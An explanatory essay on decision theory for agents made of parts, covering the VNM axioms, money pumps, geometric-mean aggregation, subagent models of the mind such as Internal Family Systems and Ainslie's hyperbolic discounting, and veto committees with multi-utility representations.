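# Subagents, Composite Agents and Geometric Rationality

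## Utility, preference axioms and agents made of parts

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. In the standard version, the agent has a single ranking of the possible outcomes. Many things that make choices do not obviously fit that description, because their parts want different things. Suppose that Ruth and Sam, a married couple, are moving abroad together and can go to Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff. Ruth likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and Sam's order is the reverse. They will make one choice, so it makes sense to ask what the couple prefers, but their rankings do not settle the answer, either separately or together.

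A subagent is a part of an agent that a theorist describes as having its own preferences, and sometimes its own beliefs. A composite agent is an agent whose choices result from the interaction of its subagents. The couple is a composite agent with two subagents. Theorists have also described markets, and single people torn between two plans, as composite agents. Subagents can vote, trade, bargain or block each other's proposals, and the composite agent's choices depend on which of these they do. According to a well-known family of arguments, any rational agent must act as though it had one utility function. Whether this applies to composite agents depends on the arguments' exact assumptions.

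### Preferences over lotteries

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one: for instance, a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability one. A utility function u assigns a number to every outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery L is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

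EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An expected-utility maximizer ranks lotteries by their expected utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this way of ranking lotteries from four conditions on preferences, the VNM axioms. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that it finds A strictly better, and A ~ B means that it finds them equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries.

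- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can rank every pair.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is a probability p such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not change their order.

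Completeness is open to doubt even for one person. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) is the comparison between making two more people literate and helping two more people to reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality does not oblige anyone to have a view on this. Much depends on what a preference is. If "prefers" only means "would choose", as on the revealed-preference approach popular among economists, completeness comes free, because the agent always ends up choosing something. If a preference is a judgment that one option is better, there can be gaps. Ruth and Sam will certainly end up in some city, but it is much less certain that they have a joint judgment about which city is better. (Committees whose members can veto changes have gaps of this sort.)

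Continuity can hold even when one of the outcomes is death, though it looks wrong there because hardly anyone says they would accept a chance of dying for ten dollars. Most people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and crossing a street carries a tiny chance of death.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. In a version of Maurice Allais's example, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The safe option pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Both options pay the same amount on the remaining 66 tickets. When that amount is $2,400, the safe option guarantees $2,400, and many people take it. When it is zero, many people switch to the risky option. Independence implies that the 66 tickets should not affect the choice, since they pay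 the same under both options. Couples may also break the axiom for the sake of fairness. Ruth and Sam might think it fairer to toss a coin between Amsterdam and Cardiff than to pick either city outright, but an expected-utility maximizer can never strictly prefer the toss to both cities, because the expected utility of the toss lies halfway between theirs. Some theorists of composite agents accept preferences like the couple's and give up independence.

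Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). The proof constructs u by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, every outcome in between is as good as some lottery between the best and worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. For example, suppose Cardiff is Ruth's best outcome and Amsterdam her worst. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 0.75. By independence, replacing each outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching best-or-worst lottery leaves the agent no better or worse off. Every lottery therefore reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility,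 and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

These probabilities are given in advance, as in a casino. Leonard Savage extended the approach in 1954 to agents who must estimate the probabilities themselves. He used a longer list of axioms to derive both a utility function and a probability function that represents the agent's beliefs. A composite agent may therefore have to reconcile its members' beliefs as well as their desires.

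### Money pumps

The usual argument for the axioms is that an agent who violates them can end up paying for nothing. For example, an agent might prefer a red mug to a green one, a green mug to a blue one, and a blue mug to a red one. Suppose it owns the red mug. A trader offers the blue mug in exchange for the red mug and one cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers blue and a cent is very little. The trader then offers green for blue and a cent, and finally red for green and a cent. The agent has its red mug back and is three cents poorer. A hundred rounds cost it three dollars. A series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it worse off by its own preferences is called a money pump.

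Composite agents can easily get into this position. Suppose three housemates buy mugs by majority vote. One ranks them red, green, blue; another green, blue, red; and the third blue, red, green. Two of the three prefer red to green, two prefer green to blue, and two prefer blue to red. The household's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each housemate's preferences are transitive.

The simple pump works only on an agent who considers each offer separately. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, concedes that an agent who knows all the offers in advance can reason backward from the last one. It would accept the final trade, so accepting the middle one would mean paying to get the red mug back. The agent therefore makes only the first trade, paying a cent to swap the red mug for the blue one, which is worth at least a cent more to it.

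Gustafsson's repair puts the payment first. The agent owns the red mug, and the trader announces three offers, which he will make in order until the agent accepts one. The first is to pay a cent to end the trading and keep the red mug. The second is a free swap for the green mug, and the third is a free swap for the blue one. If the agent reached the third offer, it would accept, because it prefers blue to red. Foreseeing this, it would accept the second offer, because it prefers green to blue. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between the red mug less a cent and the green mug. It prefers the red mug even at that price, so it pays the cent, although it knew from the start that it could keep the red mug for free by refusing every offer.

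An agent that could commit itself to a plan would escape the money pump by resolving to refuse all three offers. Gustafsson argues that such resoluteness has its own problems, but his argument assumes that a rational agent considers only what it can still get. That assumption is more questionable for a couple or a firm than for one person, since groups hold together partly by keeping agreements that some member would now like to drop. Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

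Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, reports that critics have disputed both steps of the money pump argument, from cyclic preferences to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality. He adds that the classic version covers only cycles of strict preference. An agent might be indifferent between red and green, and between green and blue, but strictly prefer blue to red. These preferences also violate transitivity, but to exploit them, a trader needs the agent to swap blue for green and then green for red before he can charge it for the return to blue. An agent who declines swaps between goods it is indifferent between never reaches the trade in which it would pay. Mongin considers Gustafsson (2010) the most interesting attempt to close this gap. That paper replaces the goods with lotteries and applies a dominance principle to them.

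### Comparing one member's utility with another's

Even if Ruth and Sam each satisfy every axiom, their utilities do not yet determine what the couple should do. Ruth's preferences fix her utilities only after someone has chosen a zero and a unit. On a scale that gives Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, and this scale predicts the same choices as the one from 0 to 1. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in both zero and unit, but both order days correctly from cold to hot.

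This freedom is harmless for one agent, but it becomes a problem when we add two people's utilities together. Suppose Sam is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 40% chance of Amsterdam and a 60% chance of Cardiff. We can then set his utilities to 1 for Amsterdam, 0.4 for Bangkok and 0 for Cardiff. The table adds his utilities to Ruth's, first on these scales and then with one person's unit changed.

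| City | Ruth | Sam | Sum | Sum with Sam's utilities × 5 | Sum with Ruth's utilities × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.15 | 2.75 | 4.15 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Each city wins under one of the three choices of unit, and nothing in Ruth's or Sam's preferences favors one unit over another. The difficulty remains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's example, where two travelers rank three holidays the same way and have the same attitude to every gamble among them. Cardiff could still be a dream come true for one and the least bad option for the other. Adding their utilities requires a further assumption about how the two scales compare, which the VNM theorem does not supply. Stretching everyone's scale from 0 to 1 assumes that each person has equally much at stake, which may be false.

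Pareto improvement is a standard for groups that needs no such assumption. It is a change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. If Ruth and Sam both liked Dublin less than Bangkok, switching from Dublin to Bangkok would be a Pareto improvement, whatever units we used for their utilities. But the standard often doesn't settle which option to choose. Among Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, every switch that makes one of them better off makes the other worse off, so the standard rules out none of the three cities.

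### Sums, products and logarithms

Numbers can be averaged by multiplying as well as by adding. The arithmetic mean of 2 and 8 is (2 + 8)/2 = 5. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, √(2 × 8) = 4. The geometric mean of positive numbers is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and the two means are equal only when the numbers are equal. A rule that maximizes the geometric mean therefore penalizes uneven results. If one member gets zero, the geometric mean is zero, however much the others get.

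Both means have weighted versions. With a weight of ¾ on the 2 and ¼ on the 8, the arithmetic mean is ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 8 = 3.5, while the geometric mean, which uses the weights as exponents, is 2^¾ × 8^¼ ≈ 2.83. When the weights are probabilities, the weighted arithmetic mean is the ordinary expected value, and *The Geometric Expectation* (Garrabrant, 2022) calls the weighted geometric mean the geometric expectation.

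Maximizing a product is equivalent to maximizing a sum of logarithms, because log(xy) = log x + log y and the logarithm rises whenever its argument rises. With weights, the logarithm of x^p · y^q is p·log x + q·log y, which is an expected logarithm when p and q are probabilities. This is why, as Garrabrant observes, several methods that people usually describe in terms of expected logarithms also maximize a geometric mean, including Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing the gains from an agreement, and Kelly betting, a rule for choosing the size of a stake. The two descriptions may still appeal to different intuitions. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation?* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating "geometric averaging" and "logarithmic utility" as interchangeable for this reason.

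If the couple multiplies utilities, it does not need a common unit, but it must agree on a zero point for each member, and no utility may fall below that point. Multiplying Ruth's utilities by Sam's gives 0 for Amsterdam, 0.3 for Bangkok and 0 for Cardiff, so Bangkok wins. Making Sam's numbers five times larger makes every product five times larger and leaves the order unchanged. Adding 5 to each of Sam's utilities does not change his preferences either, but the products become 0, 4.05 and 5, so Cardiff wins. Bargaining theorists usually set the zero at what each member would get if they failed to agree.

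Money also needs a zero point. A commenter on Garrabrant's post gives the example of a coin toss that pays one cent or $100. The geometric mean of the two prizes is $1, which is absurdly low for this bet. For someone who already has $1,000, the geometric mean of the two possible bank balances is about $1,048.81, so the toss is worth almost $49, slightly less than its average prize of $50.

### Three claims about parts

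People who say that an agent has subagents may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

The mechanistic claim is that an agent contains separate systems, each pursuing its own goal. This is trivially true of Ruth and Sam. Whether it is true of a single person is a question for psychology and neuroscience. That person's choices alone will rarely settle it, since very different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

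The weaker, descriptive claim is that the agent's choices match those that some group of subagents would make under some rule, whether or not any such group exists. The VNM theorem makes the same kind of claim about unified agents. An agent who satisfies its axioms evaluates acts "as if" she were aiming to maximize expected utility (Encyclopedia.com, *Decision Theory*), though she may never have calculated an expected utility. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argues similarly for agents made of parts that a committee acting only by unanimous consent can reproduce any preferences without cycles, even when no single utility function can. He also bets that a complete scan of a person's neural connections would look more like several optimizers negotiating than like one. The committee result gives little support to this claim about mechanism, because one undivided system that refused certain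 trades would behave just as the committee does.

The normative claim is that an agent ought to decide as a fair group would. This could be good advice for an agent without parts, such as a person who is torn between two moral theories and gives weight to both, and bad advice for an agent with parts that would do better with one of them in charge. Money-pump arguments bear on this claim because they concern what is rational, not how brains work. Garrabrant ends his post by hypothesizing that evolution inclined humans toward geometric rather than arithmetic maximizing, and he complains that ideas current in his intellectual community have pulled people too far from that inclination. Biologists and psychologists could in principle test the hypothesis. Even if they confirmed it, the complaint would need a separate argument, because people can evolve to choose in ways that serve them badly.

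## The human mind as several competing agents

A person can be as divided as a couple. Ruth sets her alarm for six so that she can go running, and at six she switches it off. We naturally speak of an evening Ruth and a morning Ruth who want different things. Several theories of the mind build on this idea that a person has several parts, but they disagree about what the parts are. In one theory, most parts are too simple to have preferences.

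### Four accounts of the parts

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky modeled intelligence as built from parts that are mindless on their own, which he called agents. A child playing with blocks, for example, has an agent called Builder, which does nothing but stack them, and another called Wrecker, which knocks them down. Both belong to a larger agent called Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep for control of the child. If Builder and Wrecker stay deadlocked, Play weakens relative to its rivals and the child wanders off to eat.

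The parts in Internal Family Systems (IFS), a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz founded in the 1980s, are much more like people. Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress*, describe a part as a pattern of emotions, beliefs, motives and behavior with its own history. Vulnerable parts, called exiles, carry painful feelings such as shame, and protective parts, called managers and firefighters, keep the pain away. A manager might constantly criticize the person to prevent behavior that others could shame, while a firefighter might get the person drunk once the shame has broken through. IFS also posits a "Self", a compassionate core consciousness that is not one of the parts but listens to all of them and makes no demands. *When the clinician becomes the manager* (2026), a paper on suicide care, treats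 the clinical effects of the Self as more important than whether it is a real entity or only a calm therapeutic stance.

Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, calls the single agent a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that sometimes fails because of the details it hides. The sequence, *Multiagent Models of Mind*, combines IFS with global neuronal workspace theory, in which a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized systems at once. Sotala's parts are brain subsystems that communicate partly through this workspace. In an online comment, Sotala adds that different situations activate different subagents. The committee's members would then change from one decision to the next, and the person's judgments could change with them.

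In the psychiatrist George Ainslie's theory, picoeconomics, the parts are one person at successive moments rather than separate systems, and each wants whatever looks best from its own position in time. It is the most exact of the four theories and the easiest to test.

### How delay reverses a preference

Economists usually assume that people discount delayed rewards exponentially, which means that each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. If Ruth's factor is 0.5, then $100 tomorrow is worth $50 to her today, and she prefers $60 now. Ten days earlier, both values are 1,024 times smaller, so she still prefers the $60. An exponential discounter's preference between two such rewards never changes merely because time has passed.

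Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that people and animals discount hyperbolically instead. The present value of a reward is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is its value if immediate, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day. Then $60 now is worth 60, and $100 tomorrow is worth 100/2 = 50, so Ruth takes the $60. Ten days earlier, the smaller reward is worth 60/11 ≈ 5.45 and the larger one 100/12 ≈ 8.33, so she prefers to wait for the $100. The curve is steep at first and then flattens: one day's delay halves the value of an immediate reward, but an eleventh day takes off only a twelfth of what remains after ten.

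A trader could exploit this. Suppose Ruth holds a voucher that pays $60 on day ten. On day zero she would pay a cent to swap it for one that pays $100 on day eleven, and on day ten she would pay another cent to swap back. If she foresaw the second trade, she might pay to make the first one irreversible, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast.

### Personal rules

Ainslie's more original claim is that hyperbolic discounters can also control themselves without a mast. Suppose Ruth has the same choice every day, between $60 at once and $100 a day later. Taking each choice as it comes, she always picks the $60. Now suppose she settles four days' choices together. The smaller rewards arrive on days 0 to 3 and the larger ones on days 1 to 4:

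- Smaller rewards: 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125
- Larger rewards: 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3

The larger rewards win, though with only three choices in the bundle they would lose by 108.3 to 110. Bundling works because the immediate $60 has a large advantage on the first day only, while the larger rewards gain a little on each later day, where the curve is flatter. It would not help an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5, since the smaller rewards would stay ahead by a ratio of 6 to 5 however many choices she combined.

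But Ruth doesn't have to decide for all four days at once. She can take $60 today and resolve to start waiting tomorrow. Here is what today's Ruth would get over the four days, depending on what her later selves do.

| Today's choice | Later selves wait for $100 | Later selves take $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for $100 | 128.3 | 115 |
| Take $60 | 138.3 | 125 |

Today's Ruth is better off by 10 if she takes the $60, whatever her later selves do. But if all her selves reason this way, she gets 125 instead of the 128.3 she could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.

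When two people play the game repeatedly, the fear of retaliation can keep them cooperating, but tomorrow's Ruth has no reason to retaliate against today's. According to Ainslie, a lapse hurts her by changing her forecast of her own behavior. If she sees today's choice as a test case, she expects to wait in future only if she waits now. Waiting is then worth 128.3 to her and giving in is worth 125, so she waits. Ainslie calls a policy sustained this way a personal rule. Once she has lapsed, she expects further lapses. Waiting is then worth only 115, so she gives in again and confirms the forecast. Ainslie's example is a recovering alcoholic who refuses a single drink because it would damage her belief that she will stay sober in future, and without that belief she has little reason to stay sober tonight.

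The arithmetic also implies that the rule depends on Ruth seeing no end to the series of choices. When only three choices are left, bundling them no longer favors keeping the rule. If Ruth foresaw this, she would have less reason to keep it on the days before.

A personal rule resembles the resoluteness that Gustafsson criticizes in his defense of money pumps, but it does not require Ruth to ignore what she can still get. Each day she waits because waiting is worth more to her that day, given what she expects of herself. A rule against cashing in early would also stop her from swapping her voucher back.

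Rules fail when people find exceptions. The alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve would not count, but the same reasoning could also excuse a drink on her birthday. Ainslie thinks that abstaining from alcohol is easier than dieting because the line between some drinking and none is clear, while everyone has to eat something. He cites studies, most of them from the 1970s to the 1990s, in which about half of alcoholics managed to quit but only 5% of dieters achieved long-term weight loss. This comparison only weakly supports the theory, since drinking and eating differ in many other ways.

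The theory also gives up some predictive power. Because both forecasts tend to confirm themselves, Ruth's incentives alone do not determine whether she waits. Ainslie accepts this, but it means the theory can fit either success or failure after the fact.

### Experiments on reversal, commitment and bundling

Experimenters test for preference reversals by offering the same two rewards, a fixed time apart, at different delays. Ainslie reports that pigeons and people regularly switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as the two draw near. In people, the effect appears over periods from days to decades. For example, many people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six.

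Other experiments tested whether animals would act against their own later choices. Some pecked a key whose only effect was to keep an immediate small portion of food from tempting them later. Outside the laboratory, people similarly buy tempting foods in small packages although bulk is cheaper, and arrange deadlines for themselves so they don't put off term papers.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling on undergraduates in 2001. They used an auction to find the smallest immediate sum that each student strictly preferred to a larger, later one. In one condition, the students then made five separate choices, several days apart. In the other, they chose once, at the start, for all five occasions. A much larger proportion took the larger rewards when they chose for all five at once. The result was the same when the rewards were slices of pizza. In 2003 Ainslie and John Monterosso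 gave rats a choice between smaller, sooner and larger, later amounts of sugar water. The rats chose the larger amounts more often when one choice fixed the next three trials than when they chose trial by trial.

The results in rats make it unlikely that bundling depends on culture or verbal resolutions. But in both experiments the experimenter kept the choices bundled, so neither tested the further claim that a personal rule holds because the person expects one lapse to lead to others. Ainslie says that thought experiments and other indirect methods are the best way to bring out people's awareness that they treat choices as test cases. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012), he concedes that people experience themselves as basically unitary and that bundling, if it is central to intention, has received "amazingly little recognition".

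### One valuation system or two

Most behavioral economists use a different formula, which David Laibson proposed in the 1990s. An immediate reward keeps its full value A, and a reward delayed by D days is worth A·β·δ^D, where β is a one-time penalty for any delay and δ is an ordinary exponential factor. If β is 0.5 and δ is 1, every delayed reward counts for half. Ruth then prefers $60 now to $100 tomorrow, 60 to 50, but ten days earlier she prefers the $100, 50 to 30. Bundling also works with this formula, since Ruth prefers the larger rewards, 100 to 90, when she bundles just two daily choices.

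Evidence that bundling makes people patient therefore does not, by itself, favor Ainslie's curve over Laibson's. Ainslie objects that Laibson's formula produces a strong bundling effect only if δ is close to 1, which assumes the long-run patience that a theory of self-control should explain. He compares an exponential and a hyperbolic curve using four rewards of 10 units, spaced ten time units apart, with the first reward worth 1 on both curves. The four values add up to 1.11 on the exponential curve and 2.15 on the hyperbolic one. The reversals over several years are a more direct problem for Laibson, because none of those rewards was immediate, so his formula's bonus for immediate rewards should not apply.

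Laibson's two factors can be compared to two parts of the brain. In 1981 the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin had already described a farsighted "planner" who must work through a shortsighted "doer". In brain-imaging studies from 2004 and 2007, Samuel McClure and colleagues reported that valuation areas that humans share with other animals responded only to imminent rewards, like the doer, while areas of the prefrontal cortex responded to rewards at every delay, like the planner.

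But an immediate reward is also worth more to the person choosing, so a brain region that tracked value in general would respond to it more strongly, even without being specialized for immediate rewards. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found support for this alternative in 2007, when they reported that activity in the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex followed each person's own valuation of delayed money. On this reading, the brain has one valuation system, and impatience lies in the values it computes. This counts against a separate planner and doer but not against Ainslie's theory, because his selves share one brain and differ only in when they choose. Ainslie adds that arousal, the usual explanation of the doer's impatience, does not easily explain unexciting lapses such as procrastination.

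### The clinical evidence for Internal Family Systems

IFS has spread faster than the research on it. In *Internal Family Systems*, Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024) counted 45,764 psychotherapists on the *Psychology Today* website who mentioned using IFS, but found only three studies that gave it some support. They also worry that encouraging people to divide themselves into parts could harm those with psychosis, whom the existing studies excluded.

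One of the three compared IFS with cognitive behavioral therapy in 37 women. Matuschak's *Internal family systems* quotes its finding that depression declined in both groups, with no significant difference. Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) ran the larger trial, reported in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*. They randomly assigned 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to an IFS program or a nature-based stress reduction program, each with 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Symptoms fell significantly in both groups, again with no significant difference between them, but the IFS patients attended more sessions and were more satisfied. According to the IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone*, the institute's nonprofit partner funded the trial, though the researchers worked independently.

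Ally and colleagues followed 30 patients in the same IFS program and found that PTSD symptoms fell as self-compassion rose. They had no control group and acknowledge that the improvement might have had other causes.

A trial of 60 people could easily miss a modest difference between treatments, so these results do not prove that IFS works only as well as other treatments. But patients also improved in a program that was not built around parts, so the results give no reason to think that addressing the parts is what helps. Even if IFS clearly beat every alternative, the parts might be a useful fiction, since a person can learn to be kinder to herself by talking to her "inner critic" even if there is no such critic in her brain.

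### One agent with noise, doubts or changing preferences

The discounting experiments have simpler explanations that do not involve subagents. Perhaps people discount exponentially but their valuations vary from moment to moment. Suppose Ruth's daily discount factor is 0.5 and her estimates vary by a few dollars. If the smaller, sooner reward is worth $60 to her today and the larger, later one $50, she will usually choose the smaller. When both rewards are ten days further away, they are worth about six cents and five cents to her, so she picks each about half the time. Delay would shift her choices toward the larger reward, but only as far as an even split. This kind of noise therefore cannot explain a consistent preference for the larger reward when both are far off.

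A better rival explanation is a single rational agent who does not know how risky it is to wait. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that this uncertainty can produce the exact hyperbolic formula. If the daily risk of losing a reward is unknown, and the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, then the chance that the reward is still available after D days is 1/(1 + kD). With k = 1, the agent would take $60 now over $100 tomorrow but would prefer $100 in eleven days to $60 in ten. If ten days passed and both rewards were still on offer, she would conclude that the risk was low. Waiting one more day for the $100 would then be worth about $92 to her, so she would still choose it over the $60.

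A person whose preferences are stable could easily look like someone who changes her mind if an experimenter compared her separate choices at different delays. But she would have no reason to give anything up to restrict her later choices. Animals have pecked a key to remove a future temptation, and students have set themselves deadlines. This behavior is therefore better evidence of inner conflict than the shape of the discount curve.

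Commitment still does not require more than one agent. Ruth could be a single agent whose preferences change predictably and who plans around the changes. Ainslie's theory differs from this only if her preferences at different times respond to one another. For example, she might wait when someone points out that today's choice will set a precedent, and give in when she has a good excuse. But a single agent who used her present choices to forecast her later ones would do the same, so Ruth's behavior could not show which description was right.

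## Committees whose members can veto

Suppose Ruth and Sam have tentatively chosen Bangkok and will change the plan only if neither objects. Sam blocks a switch to Cardiff and Ruth blocks a switch to Amsterdam, so they stay with Bangkok. If they had started with Cardiff, Ruth would have blocked both changes, and if they had started with Amsterdam, Sam would have. The couple keeps whichever city it starts with. Its preferences are incomplete, which means that some pairs of options are unranked rather than equally good.

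### Telling a gap from a tie

An indifferent agent may also keep what it has, so a refusal to swap does not by itself show a gap. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose an airline offers a $100 rebate on flights to Amsterdam. Ruth and Sam both prefer Amsterdam with the rebate (A+) to Amsterdam without it (A). If the couple were indifferent between A and Cardiff (C), then A+ ≻ A and A ~ C would imply A+ ≻ C, and they would swap Cardiff for A+. But Ruth still blocks that swap, because $100 is far too little to change her mind. The couple therefore has a gap between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with or without the rebate.

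Individuals often respond in the same way. An extra $100 a year rarely decides the choice for someone torn between two careers. A skeptic could say that this person has a preference but hasn't discovered it yet, but that can't explain the couple's response, because Ruth and Sam each know exactly what they want.

### One utility function for each member

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" whether the completeness axiom was appropriate. Aumann developed the first systematic theory without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He looked for a single utility function that respects every preference the agent does have: if A ≻ B, then A has the higher expected utility, and if A ~ B, the two are equal. The sum of Ruth's and Sam's utilities does this, but on their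 scales from 0 to 1 it also puts Bangkok first, which the couple does not. The sum therefore doesn't show which options the couple leaves unranked. In 1964 Aumann reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, though it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if the continuity assumption is stronger.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a whole set of utility functions, U. A lottery p is at least as good as a lottery q exactly when every function in the set agrees:

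p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

Here E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to u. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. For the couple, U contains Ruth's utilities (0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok, 1 for Cardiff) and Sam's (1, 0.4 and 0). The couple cannot rank the three cities, but it can rank some lotteries over them. A 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam is worth 0.7 to Ruth and 0.3 to Sam, so both would rather have Bangkok. A fair coin toss between the same two cities is worth 0.5 to each partner. Ruth prefers Bangkok to the toss and Sam prefers the toss, so the couple has no preference.

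By the theorem, preferences have a representation of this kind if and only if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. (This assumes that the set of outcomes is compact, as any finite set is.) The couple therefore gives up only completeness. Because its preferences still satisfy independence, such a committee can never rank a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff above both cities for the sake of fairness.

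The continuity axiom does have to change. The version in the VNM theorem requires some mixture of the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as an outcome ranked between them. Suppose Ruth travels with her sister, who gives Bangkok a utility of 0.4. Both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. For a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam to be exactly as good as Bangkok, Ruth needs a 75% chance of Cardiff and her sister needs 40%, so no such lottery works for both. The paper's 2002 draft instead requires that if each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the first sequence's limit is at least as good as the second's.

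Majority voting can give up transitivity as well as completeness. The housemates who bought mugs by majority vote had intransitive preferences as a group, but those preferences would still satisfy independence, because mixing the same third lottery into both options changes nobody's vote. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends the approach to preferences that satisfy independence but may violate transitivity and continuity.

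None of these theorems identifies an agent's actual members. If a third person joined Ruth and Sam and her utilities were halfway between theirs, she would never object to a change they both accepted, so the group's choices would stay the same. Dubra and colleagues prove that the set U is unique only up to additions of this kind and changes of scale. Someone who knew every choice the committee would make could not tell whether it had two members or three, or was a single undivided agent.

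### The pizza committee

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* reaches a similar result without lotteries. Its example is an agent who prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and pepperoni and mushrooms together to either alone, but keeps whichever single topping it has. We can draw these preferences as a graph, with an arrow from each pizza to any that the agent would accept in exchange:

- cheese → pepperoni → both toppings
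- cheese → mushrooms → both toppings

No path of arrows leads from pepperoni to mushrooms or back. A committee of two would behave exactly this way if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other cared only about mushrooms, and each could veto any swap that made her worse off.

We can also find the members when we know only the graph. Suppose a couple would move from an attic flat to a cottage, from a basement to the cottage, and from the basement to a duplex, but refuses every other move among the four homes. We need rankings that all approve the three accepted moves, with at least one ranking opposed to each refused move. Two are enough:

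| Home | First member's utility | Second member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Attic | 3 | 1 |
| Basement | 1 | 2 |
| Cottage | 4 | 3 |
| Duplex | 2 | 4 |

Both members gain from each accepted move. The first member would veto a move from the attic to the duplex, and the second would veto the move back.

The order dimension of a graph is the smallest number of members that can reproduce it. Both graphs so far have order dimension two, but adding olives to the pizza menu raises it to three. Suppose more toppings are always better and the agent refuses to swap any single topping for the other two together. Some member must then rank pepperoni above mushrooms with olives, and some member must rank mushrooms above pepperoni with olives. No one member can do both. She would rank pepperoni above mushrooms with olives, and therefore above mushrooms alone, but she would also rank mushrooms alone above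 pepperoni with olives. She would then prefer pepperoni without olives to pepperoni with them, which contradicts the assumption that more toppings are better. The same reasoning applies to every pair of toppings, so each topping needs a different member who ranks it above the other two together.

A finite graph always has a finite order dimension, but an infinite graph may need a committee with infinitely many members. One commenter on Wentworth's post worried that realistic preferences, which cover an enormous number of possible situations, might require an absurdly large committee. Another replied that people seem to care about a fairly small number of features of the world, which would limit the committee's size, and the theorem is compatible with either view.

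### Why a trader cannot pump the committee

Each swap the committee accepts leaves every member at least as well off as before, so any series of accepted swaps does too. A trader therefore cannot bring the committee back to its original pizza minus a cent. That would leave every member worse off than at the start, so someone would veto a swap along the way, even without foreseeing the trader's later offers. The housemates had no such protection, because two of them could outvote the one hurt by each swap in their cycle.

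The argument requires every member to be present for every trade. *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler, 2016) describes a popular way to define the welfare of someone whose choices vary, which treats her as a set of selves and counts one option as better for her only if all of them agree. Ruth's earlier self preferred the $100 voucher on day eleven, while her later self preferred the $60 voucher on day ten. If each could veto the other's trades, Ruth would keep whichever voucher she had and the trader would earn nothing. But the later self cannot object on day zero, and the earlier one has gone by day ten. A person whose selves take turns can therefore lose money even though the preferences they share contain no cycle.

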